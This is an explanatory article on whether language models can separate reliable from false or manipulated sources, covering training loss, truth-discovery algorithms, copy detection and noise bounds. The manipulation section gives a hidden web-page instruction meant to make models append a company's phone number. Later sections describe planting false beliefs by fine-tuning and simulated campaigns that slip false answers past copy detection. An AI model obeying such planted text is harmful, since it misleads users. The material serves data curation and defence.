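# Can machine learning systems tell reliable sources from false or manipulated ones, and what must training data curation supply?

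## What it means for a model to sort reliable text from unreliable

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. They run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and write the summaries that now appear above many web search results. Most of what they can state about the world comes from a corpus, the documents on which developers train them. Much of a corpus comes from the public web, so it mixes encyclopedia articles and court records with rumours, jokes, advertising, outdated textbooks and planted pages.

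People who assemble training data need to know whether a model can tell reliable text from unreliable, but the question is ambiguous. Because of what training rewards, a model that labels a page as false when a user asks about it may still have learned the page's claims, and may repeat them to another user.

### What the training loss measures

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through the corpus and learns to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. A tutorial, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), takes the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Given the first four words, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "jumps" receives more probability next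 time. The quantity that training tries to make small is the cross-entropy loss. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the formal definition, which for a single document comes to:

L = −Σₖ log p(tokenₖ | all tokens before k)

The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the sum. The formula uses only the words in the document and the model's probabilities, so it has no term for whether the text is true. A page claiming that coughing stops heart attacks trains the model in the same way as a page from a cardiology textbook, by pushing it towards predicting the words on the page.

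Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often keeps this objective, as the same tutorial points out. Other later steps change it, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write that such steps reduce some of the errors that models copy from their training text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

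Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model fresh from pretraining tends to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. They compare it to a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If rescaling some of the model's probabilities would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum, and further training removes the mismatch. But because the model forecasts text, good calibration means matching how often documents state a claim, which can be very far from how likely the claim is to be true.

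### Seventy documents against thirty

Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus answer some question, 70 with X and 30 with Y. A model that gives X probability p has an average loss on these answers of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9, and it is infinite at p = 1 because the model gives zero probability to the answer in 30 of the documents. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p = 0.7, and all of these values are the same whether X or Y is true.

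Now suppose the documents come from two websites, and that the model sees the name of the site before each document.

| | Documents stating X | Documents stating Y | Best prediction for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 50 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Site B | 20 | 30 | 0.4 |
| No site named | 70 | 30 | 0.7 |

When the model can see the site names, its average loss falls from 0.61 to 0.34. Training therefore rewards the model for learning which site tends to state which answer, but not for working out which site is right. If Y is true, site B is the better source on this question, but the model still gives the false answer a probability of 1.0 for site A.

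When a user asks the question without naming a site, the loss trains the model to give X a probability of 0.7, which is the average of the two sites' figures, weighted by their share of the corpus. Wording can shift that probability, since a question phrased in the style of site B's pages may pull it towards 0.4. A system that always prints its most probable answer will print X every time at 0.7, so the minority view never appears in its output.

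This doesn't settle what the model should output, because 0.7 is the share of documents that support X, and the user wants to know whether X is true. If site A's 50 pages all reproduce one press release, then only 21 separate texts support X, while 30 support Y. Until someone supplies information about which documents are copies, the most defensible answer is probably to say that the sources disagree and to describe who they are.

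Counts also matter in real corpora, which are much messier. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this relationship appears early in pretraining and strengthens. Conversely, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a false continuation can become more probable than the correct one, particularly where the correct fact is rare or documents express it inconsistently. When the correct and false answers appear equally often, a model that only matched frequencies would be right half the time, but small models sometimes did better than that in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026).

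### Models that repeated common misconceptions

Some false outputs don't come from false documents, so even perfect sorting of sources would not prevent them. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to multiply 1241 by 123. It answered 14812 instead of 152643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. Rare facts also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document is accurate.

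Lin and colleagues studied what they named imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high probability under the training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, and tested several model families. The largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, performed best and avoided false statements on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 said you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest said only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

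That pattern is what we would expect from the 70/30 example, since a model that predicts human text better also reproduces human errors more faithfully. Lin and colleagues also tested whether odd phrasing had confused the larger models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those versions. Some doubt remains, because they had kept 437 of the questions for the very reason that GPT-3 tended to fail them.

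TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical value, although Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, still describe it as the de facto standard for truthfulness. Larger models no longer do worse on it. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance, and credited much of this to post-training. They also reported, without explaining why, that models without post-training now seem to improve with size. Memorisation is one possible explanation, since Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, found 47% of the TruthfulQA items they audited on the open web.

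TruthfulQA scores also have problems. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the question. Evans and colleagues replaced that version with a two-choice one, though they found little sign that models had been exploiting the flaw. Namjoo and colleagues then separated right from wrong answers in the replacement with 68.9% accuracy, again without the question, using six surface features such as length and the number of negations. They caution that when a question is about a misconception, "no" is often the correct answer. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some reference answers are wrong or out of date. A high score today is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. The 2021 result is still evidence about models that had learned almost entirely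 by imitation.

### Falsehood, skew and manipulation

A misconception is only one way for text to be unreliable. It helps to keep three faults apart, because they call for different evidence.

A falsehood is an untrue claim, whatever the intention behind it. For example, a local history page might give the wrong year for a bridge's opening because its writer misread a date, with no slant or attempt to influence anyone. Checking the year requires only the page and one good record of the fact. Jokes also count as falsehoods if truth means literal truth about the world, the standard Lin and colleagues used. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) recalls that Google's AI search summaries once recommended putting glue on pizza, apparently because of a facetious Reddit post whose writer had no plan to deceive a search engine.

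Skew is a one-sided selection or framing of material, and it can mislead even if every sentence is true. A newspaper might, out of habit, report every strike through interviews with stranded commuters and never interview a striker. Fact-checking each article would not reveal the skew, which becomes visible only when someone compares many of the articles with a fuller record, such as other papers' coverage of the same strikes. Ahdritz and Kleiman's test classes a source as trustworthy if its factual claims are consistently accurate, but they acknowledge that such a source may still be selective. A model could therefore pass their test perfectly and still absorb a slant.

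Manipulation is text that someone produces or places in order to change what readers or models say. For example, a web page might contain an instruction, written in white letters on a white background, that tells any model reading it to end its answer with a certain company's phone number. The instruction makes no claim, so it is neither false nor one-sided. The wording reveals the manipulation in this case, but often it does not, because the same accurate paragraph can be an innocent post on one site and part of a paid campaign on five hundred others. Detecting the campaign requires provenance, the record of who published a document and when, what it was copied from, and which other pages carry the same words.

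A text can have more than one of these faults. An invented atrocity story that a government plants on fake news sites is false, skewed and manipulative. State-run news can be skewed and manipulative without containing a false sentence, and a curator who only checks facts will miss such cases.

### Three places to intervene

Sorting can happen before training, during it, or when the model answers. The two-website example shows what each does to the numbers.

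Filtering before training changes the corpus and therefore the model's best prediction. That prediction becomes 1.0 if the curator drops site B, because every remaining document states X, and 0.4 if the curator drops site A instead. The model is not trained on the discarded text and cannot correct a bad filtering decision, so the curator needs grounds for trusting one site over the other.

Weighting during training keeps all the documents but lets some count for more. If each of site B's documents gets half the usual weight in the loss, the prediction for X rises from 0.7 to 0.8. A gentler alternative is to place the site's name before each document, which allows the model to learn each site's patterns separately instead of blending them. Both methods require a source label on every document, and weighting also requires someone to choose the weights. A model might in principle do some weighting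 unaided. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that models resolve conflicts in their training data by frequency or by favouring sources that look trustworthy. However, a manipulator can make an unreliable source look trustworthy.

The last stage is judging documents in the context, which is the text a model receives when it answers, including any pages that a search tool has retrieved. The model has to weigh these pages against each other and against what it memorised in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that models favour the memorised answer more often when the subject is more frequent in the training data, so the earlier stages still influence this one. Recognising a bad source is not enough either. The models that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested in 2025 could all say which sources were better, but when a question came with a single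 untrustworthy document, most of them copied its answer nearly every time.

### Recognising a falsehood and learning it anyway

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training loss can reward a model for recognising false text and using that recognition to predict more of it. Being able to recognise a false document therefore does not protect a model from it during training. False statements tend to occur together. In a corpus of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that registers a page's claim that the moon landing was a hoax can therefore lower its loss by raising its probability that the page goes on to call the Earth flat.

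Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrated this with a very small model and an artificial corpus. Each training example contained two facts, either both correct or both random. Identifying the kind of example helped the model predict the second fact, just as the site name helps in the 70/30 example, and the model developed an internal signal separating the two kinds. "True" in this corpus only meant the most common answer, so that is what the signal tracked. If the most common answer in a corpus were wrong, the signal would presumably mark it as true.

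Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a single false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The resulting model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. When the claims were less outlandish, the model usually failed to find the error even when told to look for one.

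*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures how strongly a model's internal activations mark a statement as false. Before the model was trained on documents that asserted a false fact, that fact scored 0.534 and a true one scored 0.007. After training, the false fact scored 0.006. False facts that had been taught only to other models still scored 0.324, so the model had not lost its ability to recognize false facts in general. For curation, this means that a model that can spot a false document is useful for screening a corpus before training, but it may be a poor judge of that document's claims if the document gets through and the model trains on it.

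## What agreement and disagreement among sources can reveal

A curator can also judge sources by comparing them with each other, without relying on a language model's judgement. Statisticians and database researchers have studied for decades how to do this when sources give conflicting answers to the same questions and the correct answers are unknown. Database researchers call the problem truth discovery. The methods estimate which answers are true and which sources are reliable at the same time, using only which sources agree with each other.

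### Scoring sources without an answer key

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed that it is possible to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records, even when the true answers are unavailable. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the observers' error rates. Toloka, a data-labelling company, documents a version for combining online workers' answers. It keeps a table for each worker of how often they give one answer when another is true, which distinguishes a worker who regularly mistakes foxes for cats from one who answers at random.

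A simpler version gives each source a single accuracy score. Suppose that sources A, B and C each answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. They all agree on four questions, C stands alone against the other two on four, A stands alone on one, and B stands alone on one. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, here 0.8. Each source's answer then multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4.
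2. Guess the truths. If two sources contradict one, the majority answer has odds of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, or a probability of 80%. If all three agree, the odds are 64 and the probability is 98%.
3. Score each source by the average probability of its answers. A and B get 0.81, and C gets 0.63.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new scores, and repeat until they stop changing. In the second round, A and B together outweigh C with a probability of 92%, while B and C together outweigh A with only 63%.

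| | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After one round | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| After two rounds | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Final score | 0.89 | 0.50 |

By the end, C is rated no more reliable than a coin toss, so its answers no longer affect the result, even though nobody has checked any of them.

In 2007, Yin, Han and Yu applied a loop of this kind to conflicting websites, in a method named TruthFinder. It treats a claim as true if at least one of the sites stating it is right, and ignores the sites that state something else. If three sites are each right 60% of the time, their shared claim gets a probability of 1 − 0.4³ = 94%, however many others disagree. Yin and colleagues knew that this produced too much confidence, so they added a factor to reduce it. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava ran a version of TruthFinder on online bookstores.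 It estimated the stores' average accuracy at 0.91, but their accuracy when checked against book covers was 0.54.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the loop to a large part of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. Sixteen programs had extracted 2.8 billion three-part facts, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), from more than two billion pages. A page's trust score is the estimated probability that a fact it states is correct.

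These programs misread pages far more often than the pages are wrong, which could give an accurate site a bad score. In the researchers' example, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA, two give Kenya, and two don't mention it, but five extraction programs of varying quality produce 12 readings of USA and 12 of Kenya. The researchers therefore added a second layer to their model, which estimates whether a page really states what a program extracted from it. Three of the programs largely agree, so the model can treat most of the Kenya readings from the other six pages as misreadings.

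The method found enough facts to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. To check the results, the team drew 100 sites at random from those scoring above 0.9 and examined ten facts from each. They judged 85 sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the facts were trivial, off the site's topic or wrongly extracted, and none failed for stating false facts.

The trust scores also differed sharply from popularity. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score. A curator who picks sources by popularity would keep the gossip sites and lose many small, accurate ones. But Knowledge-Based Trust scores only the facts that a source states, so it doesn't penalize a newspaper that reports accurately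 but leaves out half the story.

### One good source against many weak ones

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset. A reference work that is right 90% of the time gives one answer, and three independent forums that are each right 60% of the time give the other. The reference work multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each forum divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds that the reference work is right are therefore 9/1.5³ ≈ 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

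With seven such forums, the odds fall to 9/1.5⁷ = 0.53 and the probability to 35%, so the forums' answer becomes the more likely one. But if all seven copied their answer from one page, they count as one source, and the odds return to 9/1.5 = 6 and the probability to 86%. The eight answers are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends entirely on where the forums got theirs.

Copying does even more damage when a question has many possible wrong answers. If there are ten, and sources that err pick one at random, the probability that the reference work is right falls from 73% to under 3% when the three forums are independent, because three separate mistakes would rarely match. If the three forums are copies, the probability is 79%.

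### Catching copies by their shared mistakes

Teachers who suspect copying look for identical wrong answers, and Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned this idea into a formula. Two accurate sources will often agree simply because both are right, so a shared false answer is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one.

For the bookstores, they assumed that a store is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. With these values, each true answer that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while each shared false answer multiplies them by about 400. Each disagreement divides the odds by five. If the initial probability of copying is 20%, two stores that share eight correct author lists and disagree on two have a 4% probability of copying. If one of the eight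 shared lists is wrong, that probability rises to 93%.

The formula requires knowing which answers are false, which is what the method is meant to determine. The algorithm therefore estimates copying, truth and accuracy in turn, and it has to account for copying from the first round. If it starts with a plain vote, a page with many copies wins, its errors are accepted as true, and the copies then appear to share only correct answers.

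In a small example from the 2009 paper, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five, and two others copied a source that is wrong about three. A plain vote gets three researchers wrong. Scoring the sources' accuracy without accounting for copying does even worse, because the copies raise each other's scores. With copy detection, the algorithm gets all five researchers right. Between the first round and the eleventh, the correct source's score rises from 0.52 to 0.97, while the copied source's falls from 0.53 to 0.40.

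On real data the gain was smaller but clear. Dong and colleagues reused a data set from Yin and colleagues, with 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online stores. They checked each method's author lists for 100 books against the covers. Plain voting got 71% right. Scoring the stores' accuracy raised this to 79%, adding copy detection raised it to 87%, and giving partial credit for similar author lists raised it to 89%. Being copied was not a sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten most copied stores got 58% right.

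### What the methods assume

All of these methods assume that sources make their mistakes independently. In simulations where most sources were copiers, methods that scored accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain vote. Knowledge-Based Trust did not account for copying, because the Google team left detecting it across billions of web pages as an open problem.

Sources can also share an error without copying, as when many people hold the same misconception. One version of the 2009 model gives any popular answer a high probability of being true, so it treats a popular error as weak evidence of copying. This avoids mistaking independent sources for copiers, but the model still rates the misconception as probably true.

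The methods also need sources that are better than chance. In the ten-question example, the data would fit equally well if every final answer were reversed and A and B were right only 11% of the time. The method chooses between these solutions only because its starting score of 0.8 builds in the assumption that sources are mostly right. The requirement is weaker when there are many possible wrong answers, because the true answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. With 100 equally likely wrong answers, a source could be wrong almost 99% of the time and still help. This no longer holds if the errors are concentrated on one answer. Dong and colleagues simulated ten independent sources, each wrong 90% of the time, and nine copiers of one of them. The algorithm could still accept the copied errors even though it had detected the copying. Adding more independent sources solved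 the problem.

Finally, sources must answer enough of the same questions, and on the web they often don't. In the Google data, 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five facts, so the team had to pool pages from the same site to get usable scores. Of roughly 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 had ten or more books in common. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues describe emerging crises as particularly hard, because few observers have reported anything and their track records are unknown. Scores are therefore least reliable for new events and obscure subjects, where a curator has few other ways to check.

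### Why a coordinated majority can look reliable

Suppose one publisher owns A and B and wants readers to believe false answers to the four questions on which C disagreed with them. The table of answers doesn't change, so the loop still gives A and B 0.89 and C 0.50. The same can happen when hundreds of sites reprint one state news agency. The loop measures agreement with the group that agrees most, and the answers don't show whether that group agrees because its members are right or because they were told what to say.

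Copy detection helps against crude campaigns. To test its limits, Dong and colleagues simulated 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent, and added false sources led by one ringleader until the algorithm accepted the planted answer.

| Behaviour of the false sources on other questions | Number needed to plant one false answer |
|---|---|
| All copy the ringleader completely | More than 1,000 |
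| Ringleader wrong half the time; the others copy 80% and answer the rest at random | About 500 |
| Ringleader wrong half the time; the others copy 50% and answer the rest at random | 6 |
| Ringleader always right; the others copy 80% and answer the rest at random | 4 |

A campaign can therefore succeed either by varying its pages enough to look independent or by being accurate about everything except its target. The second method became much less effective as the number of lies grew, and planting five false answers this way took more than 700 sources. But a campaign whose sources copied only half of the ringleader's answers needed no more than 100 sources to plant 50 false answers. These are small simulations, and a real manipulator could adapt to the detector in ways they did not model.

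### How much corruption a learner can tolerate

Learning theorists study the more general question of how much bad data any method could withstand. The answer depends heavily on whether the errors are random.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns a rule for spotting smugglers from the records of past searches. Each record is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers will then disagree with the records at a rate of

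η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule disagrees with a fraction η of the records. If η is 0.4, it disagrees with 40% of the records, while a rule that misjudges a tenth of travellers disagrees with 42%. Given enough records, the official can find the correct rule by choosing the one with the fewest disagreements, though the search may take an impractical amount of computation. At η = 0.5, every rule disagrees with half the records, so learning is impossible.

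Random errors can thus cancel out when their rate is below one half, but errors that someone has chosen don't. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) let an adversary who knows the correct rule write a share of the records. They proved that a learner cannot guarantee an error below ε if this share reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8% of the records.

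The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same records. Suppose that in the red world, 5% of smugglers carry red suitcases and nobody with a blue suitcase smuggles, while the blue world reverses the colours and is otherwise the same. In the red world, the adversary replaces 4.8% of the smuggler records with invented smugglers carrying blue suitcases. Genuine red cases make up 5% of the remaining 95.2%, which is also 4.8%. In the blue world, the adversary invents red cases instead and produces the same mixture. If the adversary also manipulates the records of innocent travellers in a matching way, the official cannot tell the worlds apart, and any rule misses the 5% target in at least one of them.

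Collecting more records doesn't help, because the extra ones have the same mixture. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that the limit holds for any sample size. But for the kinds of rules that Kearns and Li studied, picking the rule with the fewest disagreements works if the adversary's share is below ε/4, which is 1.25% for a 5% target.

An adversary who can choose which examples to alter is stronger still. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999) proves that no learner can guarantee an error below twice the share of altered examples, so a target of 5% error allows at most 2.5% of examples to be altered. In a corpus, the closest equivalent is probably an attacker who edits well-chosen existing pages instead of adding new ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still treats the adversary's share as essentially a lower limit on the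 error.

### Choosing between candidates with a trusted set

If at least half of the data may be corrupt, a learner generally cannot return a single answer that is guaranteed to be accurate, because the corrupt data can imitate genuine data (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016, *Learning from Untrusted Data*). Suppose half of a set of measurements centre on 10 and the other half on 20. If one half is genuine and the other is an exact imitation shifted by ten, no calculation on these numbers can reveal which half is genuine.

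The learner can still return a short list, here 10 and 20, with a guarantee that at least one entry is close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues call this list-decodable learning and show that it is possible for a range of problems even when most of the data are bad. Fake data close to the genuine data can shift the estimate only slightly, and fake data far from the genuine data form a separate cluster. A fake cluster has to be about as large as the genuine one to compete with it, and if a fifth of the data are genuine, there is room for only about five clusters that large.

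Choosing from the list takes outside information, which a small set of independently checked examples can supply. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of checked examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from five candidates to a hundred should require about three times as many checks, not twenty times as many. In the example with A, B and C, checking two or three of the disputed answers would give a good idea of which side to trust.

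The Google study gives some practical support. When Dong and colleagues replaced the default starting score of 0.8 with scores based on Freebase, a public database of facts, their ranking of true facts above false ones improved from 0.439 to 0.693, where 1 is perfect. Freebase also supplied most of the labels used to grade the results, so the gain may overstate what a separate trusted set would achieve.

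The theory also requires the trusted examples to come from the same distribution as the genuine data, so a trusted set of chemistry facts offers no guarantee about election coverage. In the simulated campaign where four sources planted one false answer, checkers could have exposed it only by checking that answer. Checkers also need evidence from outside the corpus. If they verify a claim against an encyclopedia article that took it from one of the disputed pages, they have only counted the same source twice.

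### What the bounds leave open about language models

This result does not show whether 4.8% is a safe share of false pages for a corpus. The adversary in the proof knows the correct rule, the learner's internal state and the data distribution, and has unlimited computing power. Most people who post false claims have none of these advantages and no interest in training data. Web pages also contain far more than a label, including dates, links, writing style and other claims that a learner can compare. A language model might therefore do much better than the worst case.

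Pretraining also gives a language model a different goal from that of the learner in Kearns and Li, who measure success against the true rule and explicitly do not ask the learner to fit the errors. Because pretraining rewards fitting the errors, a language model may fail to state the truth even where the data contain enough information to recover it.

The bounds could also be falsely reassuring, because they apply to the average error over all cases. A model could meet a 5% target overall and still be wrong about everything related to one rare subject. If a corpus of a billion pages includes 200 honest pages about a drug, an attacker who adds 300 false ones has written 60% of the pages about that drug but less than a millionth of the corpus.

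## Whether learning to predict text favours true claims

The training loss has no term for truth, but it could still favour true claims if they were easier to predict than false ones. They may be easier to predict because they are consistent with each other, while errors vary. Everyone who multiplies 12 by 13 correctly gets 156, but people who get it wrong may write 146, 154 or 166. A model that learns to multiply can predict all the correct answers, but it has to memorise each mistake separately.

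### The coherence argument and its gaps

The argument depends on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text probability p, storing that text takes −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts well also compresses well. The correct answers to 5,000 multiplication problems take little space because one short rule generates them all. If each problem also appears with a wrong answer picked at random from eight possibilities, storing the wrong answers takes another 3 bits per problem, or 15,000 bits in total. A model with limited capacity might therefore learn the rule first and give the correct answers more probability.

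But some true claims don't follow from a rule. Nothing else in a corpus implies a stranger's birthday, so the true date is no easier to compress than a false one. Errors can also be systematic. A pupil who always forgets to carry when adding makes mistakes that are as predictable as correct answers, and a well-developed conspiracy theory has its own internal logic.

The loss itself also gives no reason to prefer the rule. Suppose every problem appears once with the correct answer and once with a random mistake. If a model gives the correct answer probability s and divides the rest evenly among n possible mistakes, its average loss is

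−½ log s − ½ log((1 − s)/n)

This is lowest at s = ½ for every n. A model that predicted the corpus as well as possible would not prefer the correct answer, however varied the mistakes were. Any preference must come from the way an imperfect model learns, so only experiments can show whether it exists.

### One correct and one incorrect solution per problem

Konstantin Krestnikov ran such experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a single-author preprint that he has since revised substantially. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one corpus the errors were random. For example, a solution simplifying 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x might contain a slip in the last step that gives 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another corpus the errors formed a coherent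 falsehood, a set of false claims that follow one consistent rule or story. Every incorrect solution to the same type of problem contained the same mistake, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which turns 3 × (2x + 5) into 6x + 5.

For each problem, Krestnikov listed every incorrect solution that his error generator could have produced, 12 on average for the random errors, and calculated

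share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would score exactly 50%. The correct solution and one incorrect solution each appear once, and the other errors on the list never appear, so the correct solution gets half the probability. It still gets half if the model hasn't stored which error appeared and spreads the rest over the whole list of errors. A score above 50% therefore shows a preference for correct solutions that frequency doesn't explain.

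| Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | Share for correct solution, random errors | Pairs won by correct solution, random errors | Share for correct solution, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability against solutions with random errors, and 59.4% with a corpus built in a different way. Against solutions that followed the coherent false rule, the correct solutions' share never reached 50%. The small shortfall arose mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct ones got between 46.7% and 49.3%.

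The low shares for smaller models in the first column don't show that those models were biased towards errors, because small models also assign some probability to solutions absent from their training data, and this adds up over a dozen errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the correct solutions held 99.7% of the probability at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

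### Why comparing pairs of answers overstates the effect

The usual test compares the correct answer with a single incorrect one. If a model gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten errors, the correct answer wins every comparison by ten to one, even though the errors together are just as probable. This is why the pairs column in the table looks so much better than the share. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4% of pairs, 37 points above chance, compared with 9 points above chance when all the errors count.

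Two of Krestnikov's experiments turned out to measure this artefact. He had claimed that models filter out a false system more strongly when it takes longer to describe. In one experiment, he gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the proportion of pairs won from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share stayed at 48%. In the other experiment, a single false rule added an offset to a product, and he varied the number of offsets the rule had to store from 1 to 64. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when he counted only the error in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when he counted every possible error.

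The latest version of the preprint withdraws the original claim, as well as the claims that the preference appears at every model size and that coherent errors do better than correct answers. It keeps both experiments as negative controls, tests that show how large an effect the measurement can produce by itself.

The offset experiment produced one exception to the main result. When the false rule always added the same offset, the correct solution held more than half the probability at every model size, from 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. Making a false rule consistent therefore doesn't always stop a model from favouring the correct answer. This rule altered only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

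Even without any preference for the truth, a model can answer more accurately when the errors in its training data are scattered than when they are consistent. A system that prints its most probable answer will print the correct one if it is more probable than any single error, even if the errors combined are more probable. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors, and 35.5% after training with a coherent false rule.

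### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov then tested whether the predictability of errors matters, using models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The possible errors stayed the same, and only how the corpus chose among them changed. In the predictable version, the last digit of a number in the problem selected one of ten offsets. For 37 × 4, for example, the 7 might select an offset of 6, giving 154 instead of 148. A model can learn this pattern and predict which error will appear.

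With random errors, the correct solution's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%, and with errors that followed a coherent rule it was about 50%. With the learnable selector, it fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. A selector that combined two or three digits, which is harder to learn, gave 48% to 49%. A selector that depended on every number in the problem was just as deterministic, but no model learned it, and the share stayed above 50%, as with random errors.

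The models may have become less certain of the correct answer rather than come to treat the predictable errors as true. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still received 65% of the probability when compared with the selected error alone. Its share fell below half when the other errors on the list were included. The corpora also contained different problems, so some may have been harder to learn from than others, and each condition had only two training runs above a billion parameters.

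The result for coherent falsehoods also held for altered Wikipedia text. Krestnikov replaced names consistently in half the paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models favoured the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, and comparing pairs is fair here because each original has only one false version. But real falsehoods appear alongside a lot of other text that contradicts them. When he added checks linking the false-rule problems to other kinds of problem, models with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 60.5% of pairs, up from 51.4%. He didn't measure the full share in that experiment, so the result is only a hint that outside contradictions can expose a coherent falsehood.

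These models were trained on mathematics and lightly altered encyclopedia text, and they are far smaller than commercial systems, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. The results are still a reason for concern about real corpora, where many errors are far from random. Misconceptions like those TruthfulQA tests, which thousands of people repeat in much the same form, are closer to the coherent condition than to the random one.

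### How frequency competes with truth

All of this assumes that true and false versions are equally common. As a coherent falsehood becomes more common, models' preference for it rises quickly. When 60% of the texts contained false solutions, Krestnikov's smallest models preferred the false version in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Random errors fared worse. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different errors, the correct solution's share was still 36.1% at 86 million parameters, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. A curator should therefore worry more about how much false text repeats the same claim than about the total amount of false text on a subject.

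In larger models, outdated and current versions of a fact can compete. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) looked at cases where a model could give the newer fact if the question mentioned a date, but otherwise favoured the outdated one. The rate of these conflicts was 4% to 10% across four open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Frequency is a plausible cause, since documents stating the older fact have had more time to accumulate, but this comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of other differences between the facts.

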